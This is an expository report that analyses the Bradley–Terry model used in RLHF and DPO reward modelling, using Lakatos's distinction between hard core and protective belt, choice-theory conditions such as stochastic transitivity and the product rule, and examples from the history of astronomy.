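# Repairing or rejecting the Bradley–Terry model in preference learning

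## Learning from comparisons, and Lakatos's distinction between core and belt

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from people's choices between alternatives, with no correct answer to copy. For language models, the alternatives are usually two responses to the same prompt. To generalize from these choices, a developer needs a rule that relates them to the quality of the responses. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response one hidden score, and the chance of choosing one response over another depends on the difference between their scores.

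Researchers have proposed many changes to the Bradley–Terry model. Some add a term to it, and others drop the scores. This report examines which of these changes repair the model and which reject it, using vocabulary from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method that uses the Bradley–Terry model. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, a network that turns a prompt and a response into a number. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

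Comparisons are attractive because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is often much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer. In their example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments, someone asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers one of the two, and that preference becomes a data point consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. The data point does not record how much better the preferred response was, or whether it won on accuracy, length or caution.

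Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward, the single number that belongs to response $y$ for prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. It makes no difference whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Chess ratings work in much the same way, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early application to short clips of behaviour, draws the comparison: a gap in rating points between two players gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

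Nobody observes the rewards, so developers estimate them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters of the reward model that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the loss on that pair is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If it scores the preferred response 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction to the reward difference is also larger, in proportion to 0.73 rather than 0.27. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If only that layer is trained, the fitting is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses'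 features.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. No number of comparisons can reveal that constant, so a reward of 7 has meaning only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

The last step trains the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol $\pi$. Developers look for the policy that maximises

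$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, normally the model after the first step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people judged.

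This process is laborious. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method in two steps.

The first step starts from a known fact about the penalised objective: for any reward function, one can write down the best policy exactly. It is

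$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, which is why the formula is of little direct use. But one can turn it round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

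The second step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and the subtraction removes it. What remains is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\right).$$

The developer can now fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with the same loss as before and a log-ratio of policies where the reward used to be. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to log-ratios that lie 10 apart, so relative to the reference the policy has multiplied the odds of $y$ against $y'$ by about 22,000. (That is less extravagant than it sounds, since these are probabilities of whole responses, products over perhaps hundreds of words.)

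DPO still has a reward, written in different notation. Rafailov and colleagues describe their procedure as equivalent to fitting a reparametrised Bradley–Terry model. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio form can express any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore removes the separate reward network but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption about human choice.

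That assumption is still standard. Lambert writes in the September 2026 version of his book that most preference tuning of language models uses Bradley–Terry models. Preference tuning is now only one part of the training that follows the initial learning from text. Developers also use rewards that need no human comparison where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding.

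Few people would defend the Bradley–Terry model as literally true of human judgment. Lambert calls it a useful approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, and advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh pairs, its calibration and its effects on behaviour, never by its raw scores. Showing that the model is false somewhere would therefore surprise few people, and it is harder to decide what to change when a prediction fails.

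### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem found the same difficulty in physics at the beginning of the twentieth century. He argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment can never condemn a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. In one of his examples, F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener calculated that, if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of reflected beams would produce alternating dark and light bands. He set it up, saw no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

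Yet Wiener had needed more than Neumann's assumption to predict the bands. He had also assumed, for instance, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that anyone who takes potential energy as the measure instead can keep Neumann's assumption and accept Wiener's result. In general, let $H$ be the hypothesis under test, $A$ the other assumptions that went into the prediction, and $O$ the predicted observation:

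$$(H \wedge A) \Rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg(H \wedge A).$$

Something in the conjunction is false. Logic gives no hint as to what.

Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, finds it somewhat doubtful that this holds for every hypothesis in physics. Enough observed positions of a planet that do not lie on an ellipse would surely refute Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, with few other assumptions needed. But he accepts the point for theories such as Newton's, which have no observable consequences for the solar system without assumptions about masses, forces and the number of planets.

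A reward model raises the same problem. Suppose it gives the favoured response a probability of 0.73 in each of a large set of pairs, but people choose that response only 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model itself may be wrong, because the logistic function has the wrong shape or no single reward lies behind the choices. Alternatively, the annotators may have been tired, the network may have trained for too long, or the new prompts may differ from the old ones. The Bradley–Terry model yields a testable number only when combined with assumptions about annotators, training and prompts, so the failure alone does not show whether the model or one of these assumptions is wrong.

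### Hard core and protective belt

Duhem left the choice to the scientist's good sense. Lakatos thought it was more orderly than that. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he took as his unit the research programme, a series of theories that share some claims and differ in others, rather than the single theory.

The shared claims are the programme's hard core. Its followers decide to treat them as irrefutable, though nothing in the logic of the claims protects them. Around the core is a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses about things such as starting conditions, instruments and disturbing influences, which the followers change when a prediction fails. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt, which researchers can follow without waiting for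 a prediction to fail. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed sun. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, gave them size, and later included the pull of the planets on one another. He knew that the early versions were false and mostly knew what would replace them.

Newton's programme is also the standard example of the core and belt. Its hard core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation (Lakatos 1973, *Science and Pseudoscience*). In the first half of the nineteenth century, the observed orbit of Uranus did not match the one astronomers had calculated from these laws and the usual auxiliary hypotheses. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and changed the hypothesis about the number of planets. They supposed that another planet lay beyond Uranus and calculated where it had to be. In September 1846 observers found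 Neptune less than one degree from the predicted place.

Gillies then describes an anomaly that Newton's theory could not explain. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than the theory allows, by about 41 seconds of arc a century on an 1898 estimate. Le Verrier tried the same remedy and postulated a planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the shift in 1915. It gives a figure of about 43 seconds, well within the error of the measurement, and it replaces Newton's theory instead of adding to it. Although the two anomalies had looked much alike, the first was resolved by changing the belt of Newton's programme and the second, tiny as it was, by replacing the core.

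From here on, a repair is a change to the protective belt that leaves the hard core in place, and a rejection is a change that gives up at least one claim of the core. Positing Neptune was a repair, and adopting general relativity was a rejection.

### Classifying a change and appraising a programme

Le Verrier's proposal of Vulcan was also a repair, because he changed the same auxiliary hypothesis as he had for Uranus and left the same four laws alone. It did not become a rejection of Newton when the planet turned out not to exist. Whether a change is a repair or a rejection doesn't depend on whether it helped the programme, which Lakatos described in separate terms.

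Lakatos called a series of theories progressive if each new version predicts more than the last and, at least now and then, some of the new predictions come true. The model case is Neptune, which astronomers discovered while trying to explain the orbit of Uranus. A series is degenerating if its changes only accommodate known facts. These verdicts take time, sometimes decades, and can be reversed if a degenerating programme recovers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) presents progress as a matter of degree, which can vary over time.

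Calling a proposal a "repair" or a "rejection" here classifies it without judging its merit, since a repair may be useless and a rejection may be overdue. Classification comes first because we can't judge whether a series of theories is progressing until we know which theories belong to it, and theories belong to the same series when they share a core.

### Applying the distinction to a statistical model

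Lakatos wrote about empirical theories, such as Newton's gravitation and Bohr's atom. Applying his terms to a statistical model that engineers use to train software is an interpretation, and one can reasonably object to it. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) studied researchers' commitment to types of model, such as neural networks or support vector machines. They found that it resembles commitment to a research programme, in that researchers fix problems by adjusting settings or blaming a shortage of data and computing power while keeping the favoured type of model. But they add that a type of model is not a theory and does not consist of hypotheses, "at least not straightforwardly".

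The Bradley–Terry model seems better placed than a neural network in this respect. A neural network can be fitted to many different patterns, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula predicts how often people will choose one thing over another, and that prediction can be wrong. There is also some precedent in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which applies the distinction between core and belt to a family of computational models of the brain, on the ground that no single falsifiable hypothesis captures what the models have in common.

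Two difficulties remain. A core in Lakatos's sense is hard because a community has decided to protect it. No community of engineers ever made that decision about the Bradley–Terry model, so its core has to be reconstructed. Reconstructions can differ even for Newton's programme. Dotan and Milli list only the three laws of motion as its core, while Lakatos also includes gravitation. The second difficulty is choosing the programme. If the programme is learning from human feedback in general, the entire Bradley–Terry model might count as belt, as one of several convenient ways to read the data. Here the programme is the narrower one that has grown up around the model itself, and what belongs in its core depends on which separate claims the model contains.

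The changes to be sorted are these:

- margin terms, which require the reward of the preferred response to exceed the other by a set amount;
- models of ties and graded preferences, which make room for answers such as "equally good" or "slightly better";
- sets of several reward models, which developers use either to gauge their uncertainty about one reward or to represent people who disagree;
- multi-head reward models, which produce separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and safety;
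- preference functions, which developers fit directly to pairs of responses, with no reward behind them.

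## The separate claims inside the Bradley–Terry model

The formula $\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$ looks like a single assumption, but one can accept part of it and deny the rest. It contains three claims, each of which adds something to the one before:

- The scalar claim is that one number can order the responses to a prompt so that people choose the higher one at least half the time.
- The difference claim is that the probability of preference is an increasing function of the difference between two rewards and of nothing else. This function is the link function, written $F$ below.
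- The logistic claim is that $F$ is the logistic function $\sigma$.

Rejecting the scalar claim requires rejecting the other two as well. But one can reject the logistic claim and keep the other two, or reject the difference claim and still believe that a single number ranks the responses.

Because the rewards are hidden, the only way to check these claims is to count how often one response wins against another.

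### What each claim rules out

Suppose many people compare three answers to the same prompt. They choose $a$ over $b$ 70% of the time, and $b$ over $c$ 70% of the time. How often should they choose $a$ over $c$?

The full Bradley–Terry model allows exactly one answer. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, which correspond to a reward difference of $\log(7/3) \approx 0.847$. The difference between $a$ and $c$ is twice that, about 1.695, so

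$$P(a \succ c) = \sigma(1.695) = \frac{7^2}{7^2 + 3^2} = \frac{49}{58} \approx 0.845.$$

Now suppose the frequency is 0.75. The logistic claim is then false, but the difference claim can still be true, because some other increasing function could give 0.7 for a certain difference and 0.75 for twice that difference.

The difference claim does set a lower limit. One of the two responses has to win, so $F(z) + F(-z) = 1$ and $F(0) = 0.5$. Frequencies above one half therefore mean that $r(a) > r(b) > r(c)$. The step from $a$ to $c$ is larger than either of the steps inside it, and an increasing $F$ can't give a larger step a smaller probability. In general,

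$$\min\{P(a \succ b),\, P(b \succ c)\} \ge \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; P(a \succ c) \ge \max\{P(a \succ b),\, P(b \succ c)\}.$$

This condition is strong stochastic transitivity. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that it holds for a family of models with other link functions, including several that allow ties.

A frequency of 0.6 violates this condition, so the difference claim fails. The scalar claim can still hold, because the ranking $a$, $b$, $c$ puts the more popular answer first in every pair. The scalar claim requires only weak stochastic transitivity, which here means that $P(a \succ c)$ is at least 0.5.

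At 0.4, the scalar claim fails too. Most people now choose $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$, and no three numbers can put the majority's choice higher in all three pairs. Conversely, if people have compared every pair and no pair splits exactly evenly, then ruling out cycles of three responses also rules out longer ones. One can then rank all the responses and number them by rank, so under those two conditions the scalar claim is equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity.

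The difference claim requires more than strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose that for three other answers to the prompt, $d$, $e$ and $f$, people also choose $d$ over $e$ and $e$ over $f$ 70% of the time each, but they choose $d$ over $f$ 90% of the time, while they choose $a$ over $c$ 75% of the time. Each triple is consistent with the difference claim by itself, but together they refute it, because $F$ would have to turn the same difference, twice the one that gives 0.7, into both 0.75 and 0.9. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition from older choice theory that excludes such cases. If people prefer $a$ to $b$ at least as often as $d$ to $e$, and $b$ to $c$ at least as often as $e$ to $f$, then they must prefer $a$ to $c$ at least as often as $d$ to $f$.

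### The product rule

The full model has an exact condition of its own. Leave out the prompt and write the log-odds of a preference as

$$\ell(y,y') = \log \frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when $\ell(a,b) + \ell(b,c) = \ell(a,c)$ for any three responses.

One direction is short. Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z) = e^z$, the model gives $\ell(y,y') = r(y) - r(y')$, and $r(b)$ cancels from the sum. For the other direction, assume only that log-odds add up. Pick any response $y_0$ as a reference point and define $r(y) = \ell(y, y_0)$. Swapping two responses changes the sign of their log-odds, so

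$$\ell(y,y') = \ell(y,y_0) + \ell(y_0,y') = r(y) - r(y'),$$

and solving for the probability gives $P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$.

The second half of the proof constructs the reward from frequencies. Additive log-odds therefore imply all three claims, even if we don't assume that responses have a hidden quality.

The same condition has a second form, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes:

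$$P(a \succ b)\,P(b \succ c)\,P(c \succ a) = P(a \succ c)\,P(c \succ b)\,P(b \succ a).$$

This is the product rule. The left side is the probability that three independent comparisons produce a cycle in one direction, and the right side is the probability of the opposite cycle. Individual choices may go in circles under the Bradley–Terry model, but they must do so equally often both ways. With $P(a \succ b) = P(b \succ c) = 0.7$, the figures are:

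| $P(a \succ c)$ | Cycle $a \succ b \succ c \succ a$ | Opposite cycle | Claims that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.845 | 0.076 | 0.076 | all three |
| 0.75 | 0.123 | 0.068 | scalar and difference |
| 0.6 | 0.196 | 0.054 | scalar |
| 0.4 | 0.294 | 0.036 | none |

Hamilton and colleagues report Thomas Jech's 1983 argument for expecting the two cycles to balance. Suppose we can compare $a$ with $c$ only through $b$. If $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, we count a win for $a$. If both results go the other way, we count a win for $c$, and otherwise we reserve judgment. The two verdicts have probabilities 0.49 and 0.09, which gives $a$ odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 0.845 again. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The rule is sensible when there are no direct comparisons, but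 when people do compare $a$ with $c$ directly, their choices need not follow it.

Ten responses form 45 pairs, whose preference frequencies could in principle all vary independently, but the Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters to fit them.

### The logistic function by itself

None of this strictness comes from the logistic function alone. For any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, the number $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ has $p$ as its logistic. One can therefore write any table of such frequencies as

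$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,y,y')\big),$$

where $s$ is a score for the pair. The cyclic case is no exception, with $s(a,b) = s(b,c) = 0.847$ and $s(a,c) = -0.405$. This formula excludes nothing except complete certainty. A constraint appears only when $s$ has to be a difference of two rewards, because 0.847 plus 0.847 is not −0.405.

A logistic function in a training loss is thus not evidence that a method assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Zhou and colleagues prove that, within a broad theory of choice, any valid combination of loss and reward formula is compatible with any of the theory's models of human choice. So DPO's loss doesn't commit its users to any one of those models.

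### When a dataset fits the model

The proof above assumed a known frequency for every pair, which is roughly what public leaderboards of language models can provide. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In data for reward models, by contrast, each response typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ comparisons.

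*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) shows that the model fits a set of comparisons exactly when the product rule holds around every cycle in it, of any length. Suppose people compare $a$ with $b$, $b$ with $c$, $c$ with $d$, and $a$ with $d$, but no other pairs. No three responses form a cycle, but all four do. If the first three frequencies are 0.7, the last must be 0.927. Comparisons that form no cycle are unconstrained, because one can set one reward to zero and calculate the others along the chain.

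If each response appears in only one pair, the vote frequencies can't contradict the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, each pair usually gets just one vote, so there is no meaningful frequency. Such data is still informative because the network has to use one function for all prompts and responses and can't pick each reward freely.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats a preference dataset as a sample from a distribution $P(x, y^+, y^-)$ over prompts, preferred responses and rejected responses. For a given prompt, $q(y,y')$ is the probability that a sample has $y$ as the preferred response and $y'$ as the rejected one. When these two responses are compared, the odds in favour of $y$ are $q(y,y')$ to $q(y',y)$.

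The Bradley–Terry model can represent these preferences if some reward function reproduces the odds for every pair that occurs in the data. This is possible exactly when there is a positive function $h$ of single responses such that the odds in favour of $y$ always equal $h(y)$ to $h(y')$, and the reward is then $\log h$. Their main theorem on representation connects this to a property they call positive–negative conditional independence. A distribution has the property if, once the prompt is fixed, the preferred response comes from one distribution $p_+$ and the rejected response comes independently from another, $p_-$. In that case $q(y,y')$ is simply $p_+(y)$ times $p_-(y')$, and the odds in favour of $y$ become

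$$\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} \;\Big/\; \frac{p_+(y')}{p_-(y')}.$$

These preference frequencies have the required form, with $h = p_+/p_-$, so the model fits and the reward is the logarithm of that ratio. In the running example, let $p_-$ choose $a$, $b$ and $c$ equally often and let $p_+$ choose them in the proportions 49 : 21 : 9. Among pairs of $a$ and $b$, $a$ is preferred in 49 cases out of 70, a frequency of 0.7. The frequency is also 0.7 for $b$ over $c$, and it is 0.845 for $a$ over $c$.

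The converse is weaker. If the model can represent the preferences in $P$, then some distribution with the independence property has the same preferences, but $P$ itself may not have the property. For example, suppose a dataset compares $a$ with $b$ and $b$ with $c$, but never $a$ with $c$. Under independence, $a$ and $c$ would sometimes be compared, yet the model can still fit the two observed frequencies. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for data in which someone made each preferred response by editing the rejected one. Because the model can fit preferences from data without the independence property, such editing is a reason to doubt the model but doesn't prove that it fails.

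They also note that developers can enforce independence by taking the preferred responses from a good generator and the rejected ones from a bad generator. The Bradley–Terry model would then hold by construction, without any human judgment, and the reward would measure how much more often the good generator produces a given response than the bad one does. A perfect fit to a dataset is therefore not necessarily evidence about how people choose.

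### Assumptions around the three claims

For data that do come from people, the three claims yield predictions only with further assumptions. The most important is the common-judge assumption, that all comparisons come from one reward function, whoever made them. Annotators can still disagree, but only through noise around a value they all share. Sun and colleagues give one derivation in which each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's fixed value, then picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model.

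People may instead belong to groups that value different things. In both of the following examples, every judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the judges choose $a$ over $b$ 90% of the time, and $b$ over $c$ 90% of the time, which under the full model means they choose $a$ over $c$ 98.8% of the time. The other half choose at random. The pooled frequencies are then 70% for $a$ over $b$, 70% for $b$ over $c$ and 74% for $a$ over $c$. If the first half instead make each of the first two choices 99% of the time and the second half make them 41% of the time, the pooled frequencies are 70%, 70% and 66%, which violates strong stochastic transitivity.

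A second assumption is forced choice. The probabilities of the two possible answers add up to one, so the model cannot represent an annotator who declines to choose, even though some pairs may not be comparable.

The errors must also be independent. Analyses usually treat the outcomes as independent of one another and, as Fang and colleagues note, assume that the selection of pairs does not depend on the rewards. A developer who sends annotators only pairs with similar rewards violates the second assumption.

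Finally, the prompt has to contain all the relevant context, because $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the response. If people favour whichever answer they read first, the reward function cannot represent this bias. Sports statisticians have the same problem with home advantage, and solve it by adding a term to the difference in strength between the teams.

### Which step of training uses which claim

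Fitting a reward model uses all three claims, because the likelihood applies the logistic function to a difference of rewards. The next step of RLHF, which maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, needs only a function that assigns a number to each response. It works the same way if a program that checks answers produces the number.

DPO's derivation uses the claims one at a time. It first expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy, which requires only that the reward be a scalar. It then cancels $\beta \log Z(x)$, which requires that the preference probability depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues need the logistic function only when they write down the loss.

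Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that one can keep the reward and the difference claim while leaving the link function unknown. The substitution still works, and the unknown function absorbs $\beta$. For each candidate policy, one of his methods finds the increasing link function that best fits the choices. It then selects the policy with the best overall fit.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order of the rewards right, since it serves to identify the better response. The order is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but not for the penalised objective, whose best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal probability. Rewards of 1.695, 0.847 and 0 then lead to probabilities of 62%, 27% and 11%. If the reward of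 $b$ rises to 1.6, the order stays the same, but the probability of $b$ rises to 43%.

The spacing of the rewards therefore matters. The link function turns frequencies into spacing, so a wrong link function can lead to a wrong policy, as Kallus warns. His approach avoids the problem because equal frequencies mean equal reward differences under any strictly increasing link function. If $a$ beats $b$ as often as $b$ beats $c$, then the reward of $b$ is exactly halfway between those of $a$ and $c$. With enough comparisons of this sort, the data determine the rewards up to their zero point and scale.

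### What the model's inventors took as basic

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s, for chess tournaments. He gave each player a positive strength $\gamma$ and set

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

Bradley and Terry found the same formula independently in 1952. It gives each item a strength $\gamma$ and sets the odds that one item beats another equal to the ratio of their strengths. The probability of winning becomes a logistic function of the difference in $r$ only when one writes $\gamma = e^r$.

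In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone started instead from a mental process. In his theory, the impression an object makes varies around a fixed value, and a person picks the object that makes the stronger impression. In the simplest version, this variation follows a normal distribution, so $F$ is the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one. In the running example, the normal curve gives a probability of 0.853 that $a$ is chosen over $c$, while the logistic curve gives 0.845. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence would take about 8,000 judgments between $a$ and $c$, even if we knew the other two frequencies exactly.

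Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. However, *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) finds that the choice between Thurstone-type models can significantly affect how well one can estimate their parameters.

Thurstone himself was open to replacing the normal curve. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) quotes a passage in which he suggested trying triangular and other distributions and checking which left the smallest errors. He treated the hidden values as basic and the shape of the link function as something to determine by experiment.

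Luce did without hidden values. His choice axiom of 1959 concerns choices from sets of any size. Let $p_T(i)$ be the probability of choosing $i$ from a full set $T$. For any smaller set $S$ that contains $i$, the axiom requires

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

Under the axiom, removing some options leaves the relative popularity of the rest unchanged. If people who see all three answers choose $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the proportions 49 : 21 : 9, they must choose $a$ over $b$ in 49 cases out of 70 once $c$ is gone. The probabilities of choosing $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $a$ over $c$ are then 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845. The proportions serve as Zermelo's strengths, so the reward follows from the axiom and doesn't have to be assumed. But the axiom works by relating choices from pairs to choices from larger sets, so, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm observe, it places no restriction on data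 that consist only of pairs.

When people choose between two objects, a Thurstone model with independent impressions is equivalent to Luce's axiom exactly when the differences between impressions follow a logistic distribution. Yellott proved that several distributions of the impressions produce logistic differences, but only one of them, the double exponential, still agrees with Luce's axiom when people also choose among three objects. Most preference datasets consist of pairwise comparisons, which aren't enough to determine which process produced them.

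A later derivation makes no psychological assumptions. *To stay discovered* (2018) explains that one can fix each item's average rate of winning and find the table of probabilities with the greatest entropy, which adds the least information beyond those averages. That table satisfies $\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j$ for some numbers $\lambda$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who justifies the model this way is using the logistic function as a default and has little reason to defend it once more detailed data contradict it.

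## Proposed marks of a hard core

In 1968 Lakatos illustrated the core and belt with an imaginary planet that strays slightly from its predicted orbit. Let $C$ be Newton's laws and $B_1$ the first set of auxiliary hypotheses. The Newtonian keeps $C$ and moves to $B_2$, which adds a small unseen planet. If no telescope finds it, $B_3$ adds a cloud of cosmic dust that hides it. If a satellite detects no cloud, $B_4$ revises the theory of the satellite's instruments. The research programme is the series

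$$C \wedge B_1,\quad C \wedge B_2,\quad C \wedge B_3,\quad \ldots$$

In this example everyone knows from the start what $C$ is. For the Bradley–Terry model, nobody has said whether $C$ includes all three claims in the formula, only some of them, or the common-judge assumption as well. Philosophers have suggested several ways to find a core or to tell whether a change has touched it, and a few more come from the mathematics of the model. Any such criterion should class Neptune as a repair and general relativity as a rejection.

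### What researchers refuse to give up

Lakatos's own criterion is a decision by the people who work on the programme. In his fullest statement of it, a 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (edited with Alan Musgrave), he calls the core of Newton's programme irrefutable "by the methodological decision of its protagonists". As a test, this means that a claim belongs to the core if those people refuse to blame it when a prediction fails.

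Lakatos thought the refusal had limits, since researchers might have to abandon a core once their programme stopped predicting new facts. He also conceded in a footnote that a core develops slowly, by trial and error, and said that he would not discuss how. So the criterion applies mainly to mature programmes.

Musgrave objected in 1976 that even Newton's programme doesn't fit the description, because some Newtonians never treated the core as irrefutable. Capable Newtonians proposed changing the law of gravitation itself. Leslie Allan endorses the objection in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal* (2016).

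Alexis-Claude Clairaut was one of them. The Moon's orbit is roughly an ellipse, and its nearest and farthest points travel round the Earth about once every nine years. Clairaut calculated their motion from the inverse-square law and kept getting eighteen years. Newton had also accounted for only half of the motion. In November 1747 Clairaut told a public meeting of the Paris Academy of Sciences that the law needed an extra term. This term would shrink faster with distance than the inverse square, so it would affect the Moon but hardly affect the planets. The Academy's records contain a transcript of his talk, according to Physics Today's *The 18th century battle over lunar motion*.

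The calculation was difficult because both the Earth and the Sun attract the Moon. Clairaut had left out some small irregularities in the Moon's motion, and in May 1749 he told the Academy that the inverse-square law gave the right answer once he included them. Merz (1906) describes him as one of the earliest Newtonians in the Academy, so the challenge came from inside the programme.

The American astronomer Asaph Hall made a similar proposal in 1894 to deal with Mercury. Suppose that gravity weakens as $1/r^{2+\delta}$ instead of $1/r^2$. The point of a nearly circular orbit closest to the Sun then advances by about $\pi\delta$ radians per revolution, which is $648{,}000\,\delta$ seconds of arc. Mercury completes about 415 revolutions a century, so an unexplained shift of 43 seconds requires

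$$\delta \approx \frac{43}{415 \times 648{,}000} \approx 0.00000016.$$

Hall therefore suggested an exponent of 2.00000016. Simon Newcomb, the leading American authority on planetary orbits, provisionally adopted the idea the following year. But the same exponent would shift the Moon's nearest point to Earth by about 140 arcseconds a century, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's more exact theory of the Moon had ruled out such a shift.

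Lakatos could answer that a programme belongs to a community and that both proposals failed. But the criterion would then need a rule for how many people must refuse to revise a claim, and for how long, since Hall and Newcomb were not marginal figures. A community may also keep a claim because the alternatives have failed, without deciding to protect it. The criterion is even weaker for the Bradley–Terry model, whose users regard it as an approximation and replace parts of it when that improves results.

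### Reading the core off the finished history

Lakatos thought a historian could identify a hard core without finding a recorded decision. He argues in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971) that one can often judge a programme's content, and not just its success, only in hindsight. The chemist William Prout claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. He never set out a programme for defending this claim, yet Lakatos assigns him one, with the claim as its hard core. Niels Bohr may not have thought of electron spin when he published his model of the atom in 1913, but Lakatos includes spin in Bohr's programme because it fits naturally into the original outline.

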